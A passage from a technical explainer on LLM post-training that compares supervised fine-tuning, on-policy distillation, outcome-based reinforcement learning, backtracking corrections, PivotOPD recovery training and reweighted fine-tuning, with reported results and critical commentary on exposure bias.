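The company then repeated the experiment in its own setup. SFT on 400,000 prompts, with responses by QwQ-32B, brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 60% on AIME'24. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% in about 150 steps, using about $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, including the teacher's. By extrapolating the SFT curve, the company estimated that reaching 70% with more SFT would take about 2 million prompts. That would require nine times as much computation as distillation if the responses already exist, and about 30 times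 as much if a teacher has to write them. Both ratios depend on the SFT curve continuing as before.

The comparison doesn't show why the method worked so well. The teacher in the second stage was Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size as the student, but a different model had written the SFT data. A student can probably match such a teacher closely, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments of June 2026, SFT did as well as on-policy distillation in that situation. Testing for exposure bias would have required SFT on Qwen3-8B's own responses.

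In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab had Qwen3-32B answer a large set of prompts and then fine-tuned the same model on those answers. At the start, the gold contexts and the model's own contexts had exactly the same distribution, so there was no exposure bias to remove. The model still got worse at following instructions. The company suggests that each small random batch moves the model slightly away from the text it is training on, and that errors then accumulate over long sequences. The proposed drift fits what Block and colleagues found about noisy updates, but the company did not measure whether errors accumulated.

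Large developers have since extended the method. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialized teacher models, each of which scored Nemotron's own responses in that teacher's field. The usual argument for this kind of training is that feedback on every token speeds up learning. That argument would hold even if errors never accumulated.

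### One score for a whole output

Reinforcement learning from outcomes also trains a model on contexts it has produced itself. MIXER rewarded overlap with a reference text, while recent systems mostly reward a correct final answer or a program that passes its tests. In a common version, the model attempts each task several times, and the program compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average of the group:

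$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Every token in the two successful attempts gets +0.75, and every token in the six failures gets −0.25. An attempt that makes a mistake and corrects it gets the full reward, so the model can learn to recover without a teacher. But the tokens in the mistake get the same +0.75 as the tokens in the correction, and training on a failed attempt also lowers the probability of its correct steps. If all eight attempts fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

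A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per response, regardless of length. To measure how much this limits training efficiency, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model as the teacher for the original model in on-policy distillation. The original model matched the teacher's accuracy in fewer than ten steps, with roughly 50 to 100 times less computation. Distillation was the easier task, though, because the teacher had already learned good solutions through reinforcement learning. The company describes reinforcement learning as mostly a search for better strategies, and distillation as a shortcut once someone has found one.

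On this view, the gains from reinforcement learning may have little to do with exposure to the model's own mistakes. The June 2026 experiments support this view, since SFT could pass on everything that experts trained with reinforcement learning had gained on the tested tasks. But a reasoning model's responses often include false starts and corrections, so SFT on these responses does train a student in contexts that contain mistakes, although they are the expert's mistakes.

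### When the teacher reads a flawed start

On-policy distillation relies on the teacher's probabilities in contexts the teacher would rarely have written. *Backtracking When It Strays* calls the resulting problem reversed exposure bias. The teacher has to continue from the student's mistakes, such as a muddled proof, just as the student does.

*Backtracking When It Strays* reports two measurements with Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b as teachers. The teachers consistently gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did. As the text got longer, a teacher's next-token probabilities after the student's text also differed more from its probabilities after its own text.

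Neither measurement shows that the teachers judged badly. The average of $\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_T$ over the student's own choices is the reverse KL divergence, which can't be negative. So any teacher that differs from its student will, on average, give the student's tokens lower log-probabilities than the student does, however good the context is. A perfect teacher would also be expected to produce the second result, because two texts that have diverged should have different continuations.

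*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (June 2026) reports a better test, in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher finishes responses begun by a student, Qwen3-0.6B. After a short opening by the student, the teacher usually did far better than the student would have alone. As the opening got longer, the teacher's accuracy fell rapidly toward the student's. Some decline is unavoidable, since an opening that runs to the end of the response already contains the answer. But the rapid fall suggests that the teacher often couldn't repair what the student had written. In imitation learning terms, recoverability is poor for this expert, so DAgger's bound would be weak.

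The same work tested which tokens are worth scoring. Training on the first 30% of each response worked about as well as training on all of it, while training on the last 30% taught the student almost nothing. *On the Position Bias* attributes this to unreliable scores late in the response. A simpler explanation may be that the opening determines which method the student uses, and the rest of the response follows from that choice. Training only on the endings would then achieve little even with a perfect teacher, because the student would still begin badly.

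Either way, the benefit of on-policy distillation seems to come from better beginnings. The result doesn't fit the idea that the method works mainly by teaching students to recover late in a response, where the most mistakes have accumulated. A training program that needs only the first third of a response can also save computation by stopping the student's generation early.

The proposed remedy gives each token a weight that falls as disagreement builds up. With $A_k$ as the difference in log probability at token $k$, the weight at token $t$ is

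$$w_t = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k<t} |A_k|}{\sum_{k<T} |A_k|}.$$

With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, this raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems from 42.4% to 49.3% after ten training steps. By the end of training the advantage had shrunk to 1.7 points, so the weights mainly make learning faster.

### Backtracking to the last good step

In *Backtracking When It Strays*, the teacher corrects the student's reasoning from the point where it went wrong. The student writes one reasoning step at a time, and the program calculates the average probability that the teacher assigns to the step's tokens. If this average falls below a threshold, which is lower where the teacher's own predictions are uncertain, the program looks back for the step at which the average dropped most. The teacher continues from just before that step. Ordinary fine-tuning then trains the student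 on its own flawed text, followed by a word such as "However" and the teacher's correction.

With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, a 4-billion-parameter student answered the 2024 AIME problems correctly in 34.2% of its attempts, compared with 21.3% after SFT on the teacher's text. When the researchers cut out the flawed passage and joined the correction directly to the last good step, accuracy fell only to 32.1%, a difference of 5 answers out of 240 (30 problems, eight attempts each). Most of the improvement over SFT therefore came from something other than seeing the mistakes. In a separate comparison with smaller models, the method did about as well as a form of on-policy distillation (33.8% compared with 32.9%), and the researchers report that it takes much less time and memory.

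### Training agents to recover

He, Chang and colleagues tested recovery from mistakes directly in *PIVOTOPD* (September 2026). They used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating an egg. They chose it because a program with access to the full game state can calculate the shortest route to success from any point. They call a mistake pivotal if it lengthens that route or makes the task impossible.

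Of 262 failed runs by three Qwen3 models, 155 contained a pivotal mistake, and the first such mistake typically came between turns 8 and 12 of 30. The researchers replayed 72 of these failures by Qwen3-8B. The model succeeded in 8% of replays when it continued on its own from the same opening, and in 59% when the researchers replaced the mistake with the right action. Leaving the mistake in place but supplying the right actions for the next two turns worked about as well, at 58%. So most of the repairable failures would have needed only two turns of help after the mistake.

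On-policy distillation hardly taught the model to make these repairs. In this experiment the teacher was a copy of the student with extra information about the task. Failures on new tasks fell from 79% to 56%, but failures after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. The model replaced the original mistake with other mistakes, as the original's typical probability fell from 0.999 to below 0.00001. The probability of the right action stayed below 1% in every case, so eight attempts at that turn would include it less than 8% of the time.

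This happens because the reverse KL pushes on an action in proportion to the student's own probability for it, so the student can't learn much from its own samples about an action it never samples. Suppose there are two actions and the student gives the right one a probability of 0.0001, while the teacher gives it 0.9. The reverse KL raises that action's score by about 0.001, and the forward KL raises it by about 0.9.

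PivotOPD therefore uses both directions, alongside reinforcement learning from outcomes. A larger model reviews each finished run, identifies likely mistakes and suggests a better action for each. A copy of the student, given this action as a hint, supplies the target probabilities, and the reverse KL moves the student away from the mistake. For a turn or two after the mistake, the larger model also suggests a recovery action. The hinted copy writes a response that carries out this action, and the student trains on that response with the forward KL, without the hint. This recovery step is close to DAgger, since an expert provides the right action in a state that the learner's mistake created.

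Yinghui He and colleagues let four versions of Qwen3-8B continue from the same 72 mistakes, eight times each.

| Training | Recovered | Mistakes with more recoveries than before training | With fewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.3% | | |
| On-policy distillation | 20.3% | 20 | 4 |
| PivotOPD without recovery turns | 45.8% | 47 | 6 |
| PivotOPD | 72.7% | 60 | 0 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both versions were also trained with reinforcement learning, while the version in the second row was not. The 27-point gain is good evidence that training a model in states that follow a mistake teaches it to recover.

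The recovery turns had less effect on overall success. A 1.7-billion-parameter student completed 73.7% of ALFWorld tasks when trained with PivotOPD and 72.5% when trained without recovery turns. However, the version without them gave much more weight to avoiding mistakes, and an agent that makes fewer mistakes has less need to recover. On SWE-Bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, PivotOPD improved a Nemotron model by 3.2 points, while on-policy distillation alone improved it by 0.2. Recovery turns can't explain this gain because the researchers didn't use them there.

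Adding one recovery turn made each ALFWorld training step take about 12% longer than reinforcement learning alone. Adding two, which worked best in that game, made it take 94% longer, because the program has to replay the game to reach the second turn. These figures don't include the time the larger model spends searching for mistakes. Using more than one recovery turn also requires an environment that a program can replay exactly, which rules out most live websites.

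### Matching features instead of tokens

A reward requires a way to check answers, and on-policy distillation requires a teacher. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, a post from March, describe a method that needs only gold text. A frozen copy of the model turns a prompt and its completion into a list of numbers, or features, written $\phi$. Training brings the average features of the model's completions $\hat{y}$ closer to those of the gold completions $y$:

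$$L_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\Big\| \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \pi_\theta}[\phi(c,\hat{y})] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}[\phi(c,y)] \Big\|^2.$$

For each context $c$, the model writes $n$ completions of eight tokens, and completion $j$ earns the reward

$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat{y}_j)\cdot\phi(y) - \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne j} \phi(\hat{y}_j)\cdot\phi(\hat{y}_k).$$

The first term rewards similarity to the gold text, and the second penalizes similarity to the model's other attempts. In the dataset that is half "New York" and half "Los Angeles", the two answers have features (1, 0) and (0, 1). If three of four completions are "New York", each gets an average reward of −0.33, while the single "Los Angeles" gets 1. Training therefore makes "Los Angeles" more common until the two are balanced. In practice, Jelassi and colleagues add the ordinary SFT loss to this one.

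The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on programming questions. The method matched reinforcement learning on a coding benchmark without running any tests during training. Models trained with it also predicted held-out reference text better than models trained with SFT, while reinforcement learning made models worse at this than they were before training. The method also works on plain code from GitHub, which has no tests to supply a reward.

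Jelassi and colleagues present their method as a cure for compounding errors. They show that after SFT the difference in features grows with the length of the completion, and that their method has the smallest difference at every length. But longer texts have more room to differ even if no error causes another, and the method was trained to reduce this measure. The training completions are also only eight tokens long and always start from a gold context, so the model never trains on a mistake more than eight tokens old. If the method improves much longer outputs, it probably does so by making mistakes rarer, not by giving the model practice at continuing after old ones.

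### Reweighted SFT as a control

Some methods improve on SFT without using the model's own text at all. Dynamic fine-tuning, presented in 2026 at the machine learning conference ICLR, multiplies each gold token's loss by the probability that the model currently gives it:

$$L_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]\,\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

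The marker sg means that training treats the multiplier as a fixed number. For a gold token with probability $p$, SFT pushes the token's raw score up by $1-p$, and dynamic fine-tuning pushes it up by $p(1-p)$. Dynamic fine-tuning therefore reduces the push from 0.5 to 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, and from 0.99 to 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$. As a result, the model learns little from gold tokens to which it assigns very low probability, such as an unusual turn of phrase or a name it never learned.

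The method's developers report large gains over SFT on mathematics benchmarks. Every training context still consists of gold text, so the method does not address exposure bias. The gains must come from which tokens the model learns and how strongly it learns them. Training takes about as much compute as SFT because it needs neither sampling nor a teacher.

On-policy distillation and reinforcement learning also change the weight of each token. When either beats plain SFT, part of the advantage could come from the weights rather than the contexts. Comparing them with reweighted SFT on text from the same teacher would show how much of the advantage could come from the contexts.
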